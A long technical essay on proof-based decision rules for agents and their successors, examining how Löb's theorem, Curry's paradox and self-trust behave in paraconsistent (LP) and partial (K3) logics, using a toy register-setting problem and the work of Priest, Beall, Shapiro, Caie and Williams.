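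As far as I can tell, nobody has published the following consequence, which is worse than a gap in the parent's argument. Suppose the parent describes the successor in arithmetic and writes "the successor performs b" as □(b → G). Line 2 is then already b → (b → G), so the parent can get b → G by contraction, without transitivity. The same derivation works for any action, including c, the action of setting the registers to 1 and 7. It therefore gives the proof of c → G that the proof-based action rule requires. LP blocks the last step of Löb's proof, but the agent acts on the step before it. A successor that finds this derivation sets the registers to 1 and 7 and loses 1000.

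If the parent instead treats b as a separate sentence that is merely equivalent to □(b → G), the derivation fails, because LP doesn't let us substitute one sentence for the other based on such an equivalence. The assignment above (b true, □(b → G) both true and false, G false) satisfies the equivalence too. But then the parent can't approve its successor either.

In the merged arithmetic, the wording makes no difference. Suppose an agent goes through a list of actions and performs the first one, b, for which b → G is a theorem. Let c be the first action on the list. If c → G were not a theorem, the agent would pass over c. "The agent does not perform c" would then be a truth about a computation, and so about numbers, which would make it a theorem. "The agent does not perform c, or G" would then also be a theorem, and that is c → G. So c → G must be a theorem, and the agent performs the first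 action on its list, whatever it is. A consistent agent avoids this because its system is incomplete, so it can pass over c without being able to prove that it will.

The merged arithmetic proves c → G because "the agent performs c" is a glut, and it never proves that 1 × 7 = 12. Such a glut seemed unlikely for a register, but here c is a claim about a long computation, and the number that codes the record of that computation is one of the merged numbers.

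The four-line argument has a defect that doesn't depend on LP. Line 4 is both the parent's reason for approving the action b and the sentence the successor has to prove before it may perform b. Parent and successor use the same system, so if the parent can derive line 4 for every b, the successor can too, including for c. The rule therefore permits every action in any logic where the argument works for an arbitrary action. The argument is Curry's without the final detachment. If one of the repairs below restores the parent's reasoning, it may also make the rule permit every action.

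### Putting detachment back

Priest's remedy is to treat consistency as the default. His minimally inconsistent LP uses only interpretations that make the premises true with a minimal set of atomic sentences as gluts, meaning that no proper subset of those gluts would be enough. We can then infer q from p and "not p, or q", because these premises can all be true without any glut. If we add the premise "not p", p has to be a glut and q no longer follows. An unrelated glut does not block the inference. When the premises are classically consistent, the system yields exactly their classical consequences.

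This is attractive as an account of how people reason, but it does not help the parent. Whatever follows in LP also follows in the stronger system, so where LP proves c → G, the stronger system does too. Where b is a separate sentence, lines 1 and 2 by themselves require no gluts, so the default restores the argument from line 1 to line 4 for every action at once. If the rest of the theory does make □(b → G) a glut, as in the merged arithmetic with its low threshold, we are in the same position as with LP alone.

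The default also changes what counts as a proof. We can check a classical proof line by line, but here whether a step is legitimate may depend on whether something else in the premises forces a glut. A parent that wants to vouch for its successor's inferences therefore needs to know how consistent their shared axioms are. The default has the property Priest calls "Reassurance" if it never turns a system with some unprovable sentences into one that proves everything. He proves that this holds for languages with finitely many predicates and no function symbols, and gives an example where it fails once the language has a detachable "if" and can quantify over sentences.

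Beall would leave LP as it is. On his view, the premises entail only that B is true or A is a glut, and choosing B is a separate rational judgement. We normally choose B because we have good reason to reject contradictions, but there are exceptions, such as the liar sentence, and no logical rule identifies them. Beall also shows that anyone who rejects the glut option for every atomic sentence in the premises can draw all the usual classical conclusions.

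I think this is a sensible description of a mathematician, who can look at the particular case. If a system proved both c and c → G, and the registers contained 1 and 7, the usual policy would have us reject the glut and conclude that 1 × 7 = 12. We would instead decide that something is wrong with c. But the successor has to decide this on its own, and the parent has to know in advance that it will decide well. The parent could predict a policy of always rejecting the glut, but together with self-trust that policy brings back the classical collapse. Any subtler policy needs a justification that self-trust doesn't supply.

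A more local repair, which Thomas also credits to Beall, adds a rule for selected sentences. Under the rule for A, a contradiction about A entails everything, which makes classical reasoning about A valid. This repair fails for actions, although they look like natural candidates because gluts in b seemed so unlikely. If we write b as □(b → G), the system already proves both b and b → G for any G. Restoring detachment for b lets it prove G as well, even if G is a false statement such as 1 × 7 = 12.

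### A stronger "if"

The remaining repair is to add a second conditional for which "if A then B" and A do give B. Thomas adds ⇒, which makes "if A then B" true when the value of A is no higher than that of B, and false otherwise. The draft's author suggests two others. In the logic RM3, "if A then B" is false when A has the higher value, "both" when A and B are both "both", and true otherwise. In the logic LP⊃, "if A then B" has the value of B when A is true or "both", and is true when A is false. The author thinks that RM3 is compatible with the truth schema and expects the same of LP⊃.

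We can test this on the Curry sentence K, "if K is true, then A", where A is plainly false. The truth schema requires "K is true" to have the same value as K, so K should have the same value as "if K, then A".

| Value of K | K → A in LP | in RM3 | in LP⊃ | with Thomas's ⇒ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | false | false |
| both | both | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | true | true |

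The value "both" works in LP, but no value works in the other three columns. LP⊃ is slightly more lenient, since its version of the schema requires only that "K is true" and K be both assertible or both not. It still fails, because K is false if "K is true" is assertible and true if it isn't. So the author's suggestion fails for both logics. This test is the report's own, but Thomas reports the same kind of paradox for ⇒, and the draft's author noted the danger for any conditional that allows contraction, as all three do. No other truth table would do better, because an "if" that detaches can't be assertible when K is assertible and A is false, and an "if" that didn't hold between two falsehoods would be strange.

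The parent needs less than the truth schema, but self-trust also fails if we state it with one of these conditionals. In the merged arithmetic, take a φ that is only false and whose code is above 100. Then □φ is both true and false, and "if □φ, then φ" is false by all three tables. Ordinary truths are lost too. "If 150 = 200, then 0 = 1" is true of the ordinary numbers, but with a detaching "if" it is false after the merging, as it has to be in a theory that proves 150 = 200. The Collapsing Lemma doesn't cover such conditionals, because giving A an extra value can take away the value that "if A then B" had.

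Robert Meyer instead rebuilt Peano arithmetic with a detachable "if" from the start, in a system called R#. He showed by elementary means, which R# itself can formalise, that R# does not prove everything. But Priest considers the attempt to recover classical number theory in R# a failure, and doubts that any system of this kind will recover all of ordinary mathematical reasoning. The logic of R# also keeps contraction, so adding self-trust would again expose the system to Curry's argument.

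One combination does better, as far as I can see, though it too is worked out here and not taken from the literature. The argument against self-trust required the same conditional throughout, so this combination uses two. The rule now requires a proof of b ⊃ G, with the "if" of LP⊃, while self-trust keeps LP's weaker "if", which reads "not □φ, or φ". The axioms are the theorems of Peano arithmetic and all these instances of self-trust, with □ meaning provable in this new system. To show that the system doesn't prove everything, we merge the numbers from 100 upward and use a coding in which every sentence has a code of at least 100. Some of those numbers code nothing, so □φ is at least false for every φ, and every instance of self-trust is at least true. The theorems of Peano arithmetic are at least true by the Collapsing Lemma. But 1 × 7 = 12 is false and not also true, so it is not a theorem.

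An agent with this system can still prove that 2 and 6 work, and it can conclude G from b and b ⊃ G. But the derivation that permitted every action no longer works. Suppose that c stands for □(c ⊃ G), that c is both true and false, and that G is false. Self-trust for c ⊃ G is then assertible, but c ⊃ G is false, so it doesn't follow from self-trust.

The system doesn't help with delegation, however. If b is true, □(b ⊃ G) is both true and false, and G is false, then both of the parent's premises are assertible but b ⊃ G is false. The agent can safely set the registers itself, but it can't use its self-trust to approve a successor.

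## Proofs that the same action succeeds and fails

In classical logic, proofs of b → G and b → ¬G together refute b. If the agent performed b, the system could also prove b, by reproducing in arithmetic the finite computation that led to the action. It would then prove both b and ¬b. So an agent that acts on proofs from a consistent system never performs an action for which the system proves both implications.

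In LP, proofs of b → G and b → ¬G don't refute b. Suppose b is only true and G is both true and false. Then b → G and b → ¬G are each both true and false, so we may assert them, while "not b" is only false. The two proofs together imply only that b does not happen or G is both true and false. The proof-based action rule requires only a proof of b → G, so it permits b. The 2015 draft on paraconsistent agents suggested that the agent could change course once it noticed the contradiction. A reader replied that the design has no step for noticing contradictions, because the agent just looks for a proof of b → G and acts when it has one.

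### The registers with a low threshold

We can see the damage if we lower the threshold of the merged arithmetic to 10, so that 0 to 9 stay as they are and all numbers from 10 up become one number. (The calculations with the registers and with merged numbers below have no published source, except where one is named.) According to Vermeir, an equation in such a structure is true if some number merged into the left side equals some number merged into the right side, and false if some number on the left differs from some number on the right. So 15 = 12 is both true and false. The same holds for 12 = 12, because 12 is now merged with 13, but 7 = 12 is only false.

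For now, let b be a plain statement about what the registers hold, so that gluts can come only from the arithmetic. The goal is still a sum of 8 and a product of 12. The table compares the plain rule with one that adds a veto, under which the agent may not perform b if b → ¬G is also a theorem.

| Setting | Product | "The product is 12" | Plain rule | Rule with veto | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
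| 1 and 7 | 7 | only false | forbids | forbids | -1000 |
| 2 and 6 | 12 | both | permits | forbids | 20 |
| 3 and 5 | 15 | both | permits | forbids | -1000 |
| 4 and 4 | 16 | both | permits | forbids | -1000 |

The plain rule permits five settings, counting both orders, and three of them lose 1000. The veto blocks those three, but it also blocks the two correct settings, because the agent can prove that 2 × 6 ≠ 12. The agent therefore leaves the registers alone and scores 0.

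Merging all the large numbers into one is the simplest option, but there are others. *Inconsistent models of arithmetic part I* (Priest 1997) classifies all the finite LP structures that keep every truth of arithmetic. For example, we could merge two numbers from 10 upward only if they have the same last digit. Then 15 = 12 and 16 = 12 are only false, and the plain rule permits just the two correct settings. But 12 = 12 is still a glut, because 12 and 22 are the same number, so the veto still forbids everything. The plain rule goes wrong again if we change the goal to a sum of 13 and a product of 12. The right numbers are 1 and 12, but the agent can also prove that 2 and 11 work, because their product is 22.

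### Which theorems are true

A threshold of 10 is a harsh test. With the threshold back at 100, every product in the table is below it, so 2 × 6 = 12 is only true and 3 × 5 = 12 is only false. Both rules then permit exactly the two correct settings. More generally, if every number that comes up in a calculation is below the threshold, the merged arithmetic gives only the ordinary answer.

This partly answers the reader who asked the draft's author for a guarantee that proved claims are true, and who wanted to know that the agent would do better than one whose system is inconsistent and classical. The guarantee holds for small calculations. It does not extend to claims that every number has some property we can check by calculation, which the reader also mentioned, without much hope. For example, with a threshold of 100, it is a theorem that no number is greater than 100, because the only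 possible counterexample is the merged number, which both is and is not greater than 100.

Claims that some number has a checkable property are no safer, and here a higher threshold doesn't help. No positive whole numbers x and y satisfy x × x = 2 × y × y, because the square root of 2 is irrational. But if x and y are both the merged number, both sides equal the merged number and the equation holds. So the merged arithmetic proves at any threshold that a solution exists, although no agent could store that solution in a register.

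Provability has the same weakness. Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that lets us write "some number codes a proof of φ" as the claim that a certain equation has a solution in whole numbers. We can add the same extra unknown to both sides without changing whether the equation has a solution. If we then set every unknown to the merged number, both sides equal the merged number, which solves the equation. Written this way, □φ is a theorem for every φ, however high the threshold, so proving □φ gives the agent no reason to think that φ has a proof.

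Even checking a single proof can give contradictory results, as with g, the number that both is and is not the code of a proof of γ ("γ is not provable"). Shapiro points out that such contradictions in PA* involve the simplest class of arithmetical sentences, those that a finite calculation can settle. He adds that a thorough believer in true contradictions would have to call even ordinary Peano arithmetic inconsistent. In the merged arithmetic, calculations below the threshold have no gluts, so the check of g must involve a number past the threshold, however high we set it. This can happen even if g is small, because which sentences count as axioms depends on where the merging starts.

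If the agent numbers the moments and merges the late ones, a claim about all times can be true even though it fails at all but one of the late moments. Suppose the goal is that the left register holds 2 at every moment, but it holds 2 only up to the threshold and at one moment afterwards, and holds 3 at all others. Then "the left register holds 2" is both true and false of the merged moment, so "the left register holds 2 at every moment" is at least true. Similarly, "the successor never sets the registers to 1 and 7" is at least true if the successor avoids doing so up to the threshold and at one later moment. A higher threshold postpones the problem, which is enough for a task with a deadline but not for an endless chain of successors.

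### The stricter rule

The reader who objected that the agent doesn't notice contradictions also suggested a stricter rule, under which the agent must prove both b → G and ¬(b → ¬G). The reader expected this rule to bring back the difficulties of consistent logics, since it in effect requires b to *consistently* achieve G. The draft's author disagreed and thought paraconsistent agents should have to follow it. The author argued that the rule requires only that b imply that G is "only true", which is one of LP's values.

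With LP's own "if", the rule instead requires the agent to prove, before it may perform b, that it will perform b and that the goal will be achieved. This is because b → ¬G means "not b, or not G", so its negation means "b and G", and the other half of the rule, b → G, follows from that. If b and G are gluts, "b and G" is a glut too, which is enough for a proof, so the rule doesn't require G to be only true.

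Requiring an agent to prove that it will act before it acts is odd, but harmless in classical arithmetic. Suppose the agent performs b exactly when it proves "b and G". If b is the setting 2 and 6, the system already proves b → G, so a proof of b gives a proof of "b and G". Hence b is equivalent to its own provability, □b, which makes it the kind of sentence Henkin asked about. Löb's theorem, which keeps the parent from trusting its successor, here makes b provable, so the agent finds the proof and sets the registers to 2 and 6. If c is the setting 1 and 7, a proof of "c and G" would lead to 1 × 7 = 12, so a consistent system has no such proof.

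Löb's theorem can't be used this way in LP, because its proof fails there. In his Inference essay, Priest says it is unknown whether inconsistent arithmetics of this kind prove Henkin's sentence. LP doesn't let us swap equivalent sentences, so b, which is □("b and G"), need not behave exactly like Henkin's sentence. In some cases, though, we can work out whether each is a theorem. If the codes of both sentences lie past the threshold, □φ is both true and false for the two relevant sentences φ, so Henkin's sentence, b and their negations are all theorems. If we write □ as an equation, Henkin's sentence and b are theorems whatever the threshold. These arguments cover only those structures and those ways of writing □, not every inconsistent arithmetic.

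When b is a theorem for every action, the stricter rule depends on G alone. Suppose first that G is just the arithmetic of the setting, for example "1 + 7 = 8 and 1 × 7 = 12". Then the stricter rule forbids 1 and 7. This improves on the plain rule, which permitted every action when b was a claim about provability. But with the threshold at 10, the stricter rule still permits 3 and 5.

But we might instead let G be the claim that the registers end up holding numbers with the right sum and product. Since the agent sets the registers, G then says that the agent sets them to 2 and 6 or to 6 and 2. Each of these two claims is a glut if we describe the agent's actions by its proofs, so G is a glut too. For the setting 1 and 7, both c and G are then at least true, and the stricter rule permits the agent to lose 1000. The designer has to choose the right wording for the goal, because the rule doesn't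 determine it.

The rule doesn't help with delegation either, because the parent's argument still fails when the claim that the successor had a proof is both true and false.

A different "if" can change what the rule requires. With Thomas's ⇒, which is true only when the first part has no higher value than the second, the two halves of the rule together hold exactly when b is at least true and G is only true. This is close to the draft's intended result. The drawback is that ⇒ can distinguish "only true" from "both". The next few paragraphs cover the dispute over that ability.

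### Saying that something is only true

Dialetheists, philosophers who accept true contradictions, have argued with their critics about this for decades. Terence Parsons described it in 1990 as a problem about disagreement. If you assert A and Priest replies "not A", he would normally be disagreeing with you, but he might think both are true. Even if he says "A is not true", he might think that A is also true.

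Shapiro develops the objection in *The Law of Non-Contradiction* (Priest, Beall and Armour-Garb, 2004), a collection of essays for and against dialetheism. The obvious way to say that A is not a glut, "not both A and not A", does not rule out a glut, because LP makes that sentence at least true whatever A is. If A is a glut, then "A and not A" is a glut, and so is its negation. If the rule also required the agent to prove in this way that G is not a glut, nothing would change, because the agent would have the proof at once, even for 3 and 5 with the threshold at 10.

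Requiring a sentence to be "true and not false" is no better than requiring it to be true if "false" just means "not true", because every true sentence then qualifies, including the liar sentence. Priest tentatively distinguishes being false from not being true, but Shapiro finds that this hardly helps, since the liar sentence still comes out as false and not true. Shapiro thinks "consistent" may have the same defect. If we explain "not" in the usual way, so that "not A" is true exactly when A is not true, then every theory is consistent, even the one that contains every sentence. A parent agent that proved its successor's system consistent in this sense would therefore learn nothing about the successor.

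Priest replies that dialetheists can use the words "true and not false" to say that something is true and not false. They can't guarantee that what they say is consistent, but according to Priest nobody can. A classical logician who says "not A" may later accept A too, and the only penalty is that every statement then follows.

He also distinguishes rejecting A from accepting "not A". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998) explains, to reject A is to refuse to believe it, and a dialetheist can express this by denying A. This seems to explain how a dialetheist can disagree with someone, and a designer could build an agent that refuses to act on certain sentences. But Shapiro points out that denial is an act, so it can't go after "if". A dialetheist can deny what Karl said, but has no obvious way to suppose that Karl is mistaken and see what follows. The parent has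 to make this kind of supposition, because it considers what would happen if its successor found a proof of b → G, and the successor has not yet accepted or rejected anything.

Priest allows that norms can conflict. One example is the sentence "It is irrational to assert this sentence". Asserting it is irrational, because you would be asserting something while also asserting that it is irrational to do so. But this argument establishes the sentence, so it is rational to assert it. Priest accepts both conclusions and says that one is "damned if one does, and damned if one doesn't". But if a machine's theory proves both that the rule permits b and that the rule forbids b, its program will still either set the registers or not, and the designer has to decide which.

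Littmann and Simmons, in the same collection, argue that everyone's behaviour relies on a notion of being false and in no way true. People who step into a road, for example, normally believe this of the claim that the road is full of speeding cars. Littmann and Simmons then ask what value a dialetheist gives to "1 + 1 = 3" and consider a sentence that attributes this same value to itself. A dialetheist would normally call such a sentence both true and false. But if it is true, it has the same value as "1 + 1 = 3", so it is not true at all. A dialetheist can accept this contradiction too, but then the value no longer rules out truth, which was its purpose. An agent that can lose 1000 likewise needs "this setting fails" to rule out "this setting works".

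### Making contradictions costly

One way to exclude a sentence is to say that if it were true, everything would be true. Priest uses a strong "if" that holds only when the second part follows logically from the first. Beall (2013), in *Shrieking against gluts*, objects that such a statement is almost never true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "Alice had spaghetti for dinner", which may be simply false, though nothing absurd would follow if it were true.

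Beall instead extends his rule for selected sentences to whole predicates. If we think that a predicate never produces gluts in some theory, we add the rule that any glut involving it entails everything. He calls this "shrieking" the predicate, after the exclamation mark that logicians use for "A and not A". If we shriek every predicate of a theory, the theory is either consistent or trivial (it contains every sentence). Beall argues that classical logicians have no stronger guarantee than this, although their logic provides it for every theory and a dialetheist has to add the rules to each theory separately.

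Scharp, in *Shrieking in the Face of Vengeance*, objects that this changes the subject. If Hilary says that general relativity is true and not true, and Susan replies that it is just true, Susan seems to contradict Hilary. But on Beall's account, she is talking about a different theory, general relativity with shriek rules added. Scharp also thinks it implausible that ordinary remarks about park benches and spider webs contain hidden shriek rules. These are good objections to an account of English, but they matter less for an agent, because its designer can choose any theory.

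If shrieking makes a theory trivial, a mathematician will abandon the theory, but an agent that follows the proof-based action rule will find in it a proof that every action succeeds. Shrieking equality makes the theory trivial when the threshold is 10, because 12 = 12 is then a glut. Shrieking "is provable" does the same in any LP system with self-trust and necessitation, because □γ is a glut. A designer can safely shriek only predicates that have no gluts, where the shriek rules never apply, and the gluts that the parent worries about are in "is provable".

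### An operator for "only true"

Suppose we add the missing notion, writing JA for "A is only true". JA is only true if A is only true, and only false otherwise. Scharp describes how a language that already has the truth schema becomes trivial if we add a predicate like this that applies to sentences by name. Take "This sentence is not only true". If it is only true, then what it states holds, so it is not only true. If it is false, or both true and false, then it is not only true, which is what it states, so it is only true. The sentence therefore cannot have any of the three values.

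The agent's language has no truth predicate, however, and J can be an operator like "not", which attaches to sentences directly. J is useful here because merging never removes a truth value. A sentence that is false in ordinary arithmetic is still false in the merged arithmetic, though it may also be true there, so any sentence that is *only* true after the merging was true before it. If the agent performs b only after proving J(b → G), where b and G are ordinary arithmetical sentences, then the goal is achieved whenever it performs b.

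With the threshold at 10, this agent does nothing, because 12 = 12 is a glut. With the threshold at 100, it can set the registers to 2 and 6. For 1 and 7, if b is a claim about provability, b → G is at best a glut, so the agent has no proof of J(b → G). The LP form of self-trust also still holds for every sentence whose code is past the threshold, even if the sentence contains J, because □φ is still at least false.

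The parent's argument failed in the case where "the successor proved b → G" is a glut, so the parent needs a stronger kind of trust. With J we can state it as J¬□φ ∨ φ, which says that either it is only true that φ is not provable, or φ holds. This would repair the argument, because if "φ is provable" were a glut, the first half would be false and φ would have to hold.

But any system with necessitation becomes trivial if it has this principle. Let κ be the sentence J¬□κ, "it is only true that κ is not provable". The principle for κ is then "κ or κ", so κ is a theorem, and by necessitation so is □κ. But κ says that □κ is only false, and □κ can't be both at least true and only false. No interpretation makes both theorems assertible, so every sentence follows from them. The operator makes it safe for the agent to set the registers itself, but adding the trust that would let it delegate makes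 the system trivial again.

### Looking for a proof of failure

The agent can also handle conflicting proofs outside its logic. In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap considered a computer that answers questions from what several people have told it. For each basic sentence, the computer records whether it has been told that the sentence is true, that it is false, both, or neither. "Both" describes the computer's information, so the world may still be consistent. An agent could treat its proofs the same way. If it found proofs of both b → G and b → ¬G, it would record the conflict and leave the registers unchanged.

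To rule out a proof of failure, the agent has to look for one. In the merged arithmetic with the threshold at 10, it can decide whether b → ¬G is a theorem by checking eleven numbers. It is less clear whether this is possible in other inconsistent arithmetics. According to Tedder, in *On Consistency and Decidability in Some Paraconsistent Arithmetics*, the usual way of showing that no program can decide what a theory proves relies on assumptions about consistency, so it doesn't automatically carry over. If there is no such program, an agent that insisted on ruling out every proof of failure might search forever. The practical version of the rule limits the search. After finding a proof of b → G, the agent checks all proofs up to some length and acts if none of them proves b → ¬G.

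A limit can even separate the good settings from the bad ones. Suppose the axioms contain the usual rules of calculation, and the merging comes from a single additional axiom, 10 = 11. The agent can prove 12 = 12 in one line, while a proof of 12 ≠ 12 has to go through 12 = 13. Ordinary calculation refutes 15 = 12 at once, but to prove it we have to add numbers to both sides of 10 = 11 and chain the results. If the agent follows the shorter proof, it therefore chooses 2 and 6 and avoids 3 and 5. But this depends on which axioms we happen to use. If we add 15 = 12 as another axiom, the theorems stay the same, but success with 3 and 5 now has a proof as short as its refutation. Whittle's objection to systems that prefer the shorter proof also applies here.

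The limit might also help a parent because whether the successor has found a proof up to a fixed length is a finite matter, which need not be a glut. But classical arithmetic can already justify trust in such proofs if the parent goes through all of them and checks what each one proves, and the parent would then be doing the successor's work. To avoid this, the designer could add this limited trust as an axiom for every sentence. Then "this sentence has no proof up to the limit" has a proof of a few lines, by the same argument as for γ. If the limit allows proofs of that length, it is both true and false that such a proof exists, even though this is a finite matter. The parent would then need some further reason to think that the successor's report about b is not a glut too.

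## Claims about a successor that are neither true nor false

An agent that reasons in LP can prove too much. In a partial logic the danger is that it proves too little. Strong Kleene logic, K3, allows gaps but no gluts. Pawlowski and Urbaniak (2021), in *Informal Provability, First-Order BAT Logic and First Steps Towards a Formal Theory*, give its tables, which come to this:

| A | B | A and B | A or B | if A then B |
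|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | gap | gap | true | gap |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| gap | true | gap | true | true |
| gap | gap | gap | gap | gap |
| gap | false | false | gap | gap |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | gap | false | gap | true |
| false | false | false | false | true |

In K3, "not" swaps true and false and leaves a gap as it is. K3 has the same truth tables as LP, with "gap" in place of "both", but its standard for assertion is stricter. We may assert only what is true, and an inference is valid if it never leads from true premises to a conclusion that isn't true.

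K3 has no logical truths, not even "if b then b". If every basic sentence is a gap, then by the middle row of the table every compound of those sentences is a gap too.

In exchange, K3 keeps the inferences that LP lost. Detachment and chaining conditionals are both valid. If b → G and b → ¬G are both true, b must be false, so proofs of success and failure together refute the action, as they do classically.

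Contraction is also valid in K3, and the shortest version of the collapse used no rules for "if" except contraction and detachment. A K3 system with necessitation and □φ → φ for every φ therefore still proves everything. At most, the parent can have trust as a rule that lets it infer φ from □φ. Kripke's construction for truth suggests how. We start with a predicate that applies to nothing, then count it as true of the sentences that were true at the previous stage and false of those that were false, and continue until nothing changes. At the end, □φ has the same value as φ. So φ follows from □φ, but the conditional □φ → φ has no truth value whenever φ has none.

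### What the parent loses

With K3 and no other axioms, an agent that waits for proofs never acts. We can easily fix this for the registers by adding "A or not A" as an axiom for every sentence of ordinary arithmetic, so that those sentences obey classical logic again. The agent can then prove that 2 and 6 have the right sum and product, and b → G is true even if b is a gap, because a conditional with a true second part is true. An agent with true axioms also never sets the registers to 1 and 7 because of a proof, since detachment would then give the false result 1 × 7 = 12.

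Delegation is harder, because the parent's argument relied on the premise that the successor either acts or doesn't. This premise is an instance of excluded middle, which isn't a law of K3. Reasoning by cases is valid in K3, so the argument works if the parent has the premise. Without it, the parent can't even turn "success follows from action" into the conditional "if the successor acts, it succeeds". For the same reason, "if b then b" may be neither true nor false, even though b follows from b.

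The claim that a successor acts can be a gap, meaning neither true nor false. Suppose we design a successor to set the registers to 2 and 6 if the liar sentence is true, and otherwise to leave them alone. (Neither this successor nor the next has a published source.) On Kripke's account the liar sentence is a gap, so "the successor acts" is a gap. "Success" and "no change" are then gaps too, and so is "success or no change". The parent can't approve the successor, even though the only two things the successor could do score 20 and 0.

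A more difficult successor sets the registers to 1 and 7 if the sentence σ, "building this successor ends in success or no change", is true, and otherwise does nothing. Setting the registers to 1 and 7 never succeeds, so σ holds exactly when the successor does nothing, which happens exactly when σ is not true. The parent's standard for approving this successor is therefore a liar sentence.

No machine could run either program, because no procedure tests whether an arbitrary sentence is true. A machine can only look for proofs. If the second successor searches for a proof of σ in the system it shares with its parent, σ amounts to "σ is not provable", which is Gödel's sentence. If that system is consistent, the search never succeeds and the registers stay at 0. The successor's behavior is then fully determined and σ is true, but the parent still can't prove σ.

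### Why the parent can't have the case split

A machine either sets its registers or doesn't, so a designer might add excluded middle for claims about what the successor does and allow gaps elsewhere. Let c again be the action of setting the registers to 1 and 7, and suppose the successor performs c exactly if c → G is provable, so c amounts to □(c → G). The parent trusts proofs only by the rule, not by the conditional. The following derivation, which also has no published source, shows the consequence.

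1. Suppose c. Then □(c → G).
2. c → G. The trust rule.
3. G. Detachment, from the supposition and line 2.
4. c → G. We have "c or not c". In the first case G holds by lines 1 to 3, and in the second "not c" holds, so either way we have "not c, or G".
5. □(c → G), and so c. Necessitation.
6. G. Detachment.

The successor has its proof, and the system has proved that 1 × 7 = 12. Everything here is valid in K3 except the added premise "c or not c". If we describe the successor classically, the case split returns and so does Löb's theorem, since the box then stands for an ordinary fact about finite lists. If we let c be neither true nor false, line 4 fails and the system can stay consistent, but the parent can't derive "success or no change". So the parent needs "c or not c" to approve the successor, but that same premise would let the successor do the wrong thing.

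Weaver leaves the law of excluded middle out of his account of assertibility for the related reason that proofs which refer to one another may be neither definitely valid nor definitely invalid.

### Whether doing nothing is safe

In the register problem, losing the case split only slows the parent down, since it can work through the 81 pairs of numbers itself.

But suppose the registers control the cooling of a plant, which overheats if they still hold 0 at noon, and that overheating also means a loss of 1000. "Success or no change" is then no longer reassuring, because no change is a disaster. The parent needs a proof that the successor will act, and a truth-value gap rules out such a proof. Doing nothing itself is no better. Picking one of the other 80 pairs at random would work one time in 40 and could turn out no worse than waiting, but the proof-based action rule forbids it.

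The rule lets the machine do nothing without a proof. If we removed this exemption and required a proof of success for leaving the registers alone too, the rule would forbid every option, but the registers would still hold some pair of numbers at noon. So the designer has to choose what the machine does when it has no proof, based on the payoffs. A shortage of proofs leads to nothing worse than a missed opportunity only if that default is harmless.

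### Turning a claim down without refuting it

An agent that has no proof of b → G hasn't thereby proved that b fails. This difference matters more when a sentence can be neither true nor false, because its negation is then neither true nor false as well, and the agent has no true sentence to assert in either case. In *Paradox and Belief*, Caie (2011) describes the orthodox response, which he finds in Hartry Field (2008) among others, that someone who thinks a sentence is indeterminate should reject both the sentence and its negation. Rejecting a sentence here means having very little confidence in it, so one's confidence in A and in "not A" adds up to less than 1.

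A proof-based agent behaves as if it rejected everything it hasn't proved. This is safe where inaction is safe, but the agent can't tell a claim that is neither true nor false from one whose proof it hasn't found yet. The parent also can't easily use the successor's rejection of a claim as a premise, because it would have to prove that the successor will never find a proof of the claim. As in settings 1 and 7, a consistent classical system can't prove that.

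Caie thinks the orthodox response is wrong even for ideal thinkers. He imagines an agent, Alpha, who always knows what it believes, and lets β be the sentence "Alpha does not believe that β is true". Rational agents shouldn't hold contradictory beliefs, and should believe what their evidence makes certain. If Alpha believes β, it can tell that β is false; if it doesn't, it can tell that β is true. In classical logic, Alpha either believes β or doesn't, so it can't satisfy both requirements. Caie therefore gives up excluded middle for "Alpha believes β" and holds that it is indeterminate whether Alpha believes β.

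If Alpha also follows the policy of rejection, it rejects β, because it can tell that its belief in β is indeterminate and hence that β is too. Rejecting β means not believing it, which makes β true. Alpha can tell that β is true, so it ought to believe β. This argument doesn't use excluded middle, so allowing gaps doesn't block it. Caie concludes that when a claim is indeterminate, it should also be indeterminate whether a rational agent believes it. *A Paradox of Rejection* builds a liar-like puzzle from rejection alone, without any notion of truth, and accepts that even ideal agents must fall short somewhere.

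It is hard to see how a machine could follow Caie's advice. He considers the worry that neural or functional states don't have gaps, and replies that beliefs need not correspond one by one to such states. On a holistic view, a mind has one overall picture of how things might be, and we read individual beliefs off it. He grants that indeterminate belief may be incompatible with the rival view, on which each belief is a separate item in the mind. An agent that acts on stored proofs fits the rival view almost perfectly. Such an agent avoids Alpha's trouble by knowing less about itself. If "believes" means "proves", β is Gödel's sentence, and a consistent classical agent never proves β or that it won't prove β.

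Claims about a successor might also lack truth values simply because they concern the future. Rejection looks especially bad here. Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, points out that we have middling confidence that a spinning coin will land heads, but this policy would have us utterly reject both "heads" and "not heads". *Indeterminacy and Triviality* calls the policy intolerable for an open future. *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future* examines the view that claims about an open future are neither true nor false, and concludes that if such claims are indeterminate, we need another account of what that means. A parent that merely doesn't know what its successor will do is better off treating its ignorance as ordinary uncertainty.

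### Acting on an indeterminate claim

An agent sometimes has to act even when a claim about its successor is neither true nor false. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, describes a person about to enter a machine that will change them so much that it is indeterminate whether they survive as the person who comes out. They care only about their own future, and a broker offers them an investment that costs a little now and will make the person who comes out rich.

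| | Survives | Does not survive |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | -100 |
| Refuse | 10 | -90 |

If survival were a matter of chance, at 50%, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing one of -40. Indeterminacy provides no such odds. Williams instead considers all the acceptable ways of making the unclear claims precise, called sharpenings. On each sharpening every claim is true or false, so excluded middle holds on all of them. He compares several rules for choosing:

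- *Caprice* permits any option that is best on at least one sharpening. Here it permits both.
- *Randomize* has the investor choose at random, giving each option a chance equal to the share of sharpenings that favour it.
- A rule of Isaac Levi's picks, roughly, whichever of the admissible options has the better worst case. Here that means refusing, since -90 is better than -100.

The rules differ on a successor that sets the registers to 2 and 6 on half the sharpenings and to 1 and 7 on the other half. Caprice lets the parent build it or not, and Randomize has the parent build it half the time. Both rules seem reckless, because the parent could lose 1000 and gain only 20. Under Levi's rule, as under the proof-based action rule, the parent does not build the successor.

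The successor that obeyed the liar sentence, by contrast, scores either 20 or 0 on every sharpening. "Success or no change" is therefore true on every sharpening, although neither "success" nor "no change" is. Building this successor can't do harm, and a parent that accepted truth on every sharpening as sufficient could approve it, which it couldn't do in K3.

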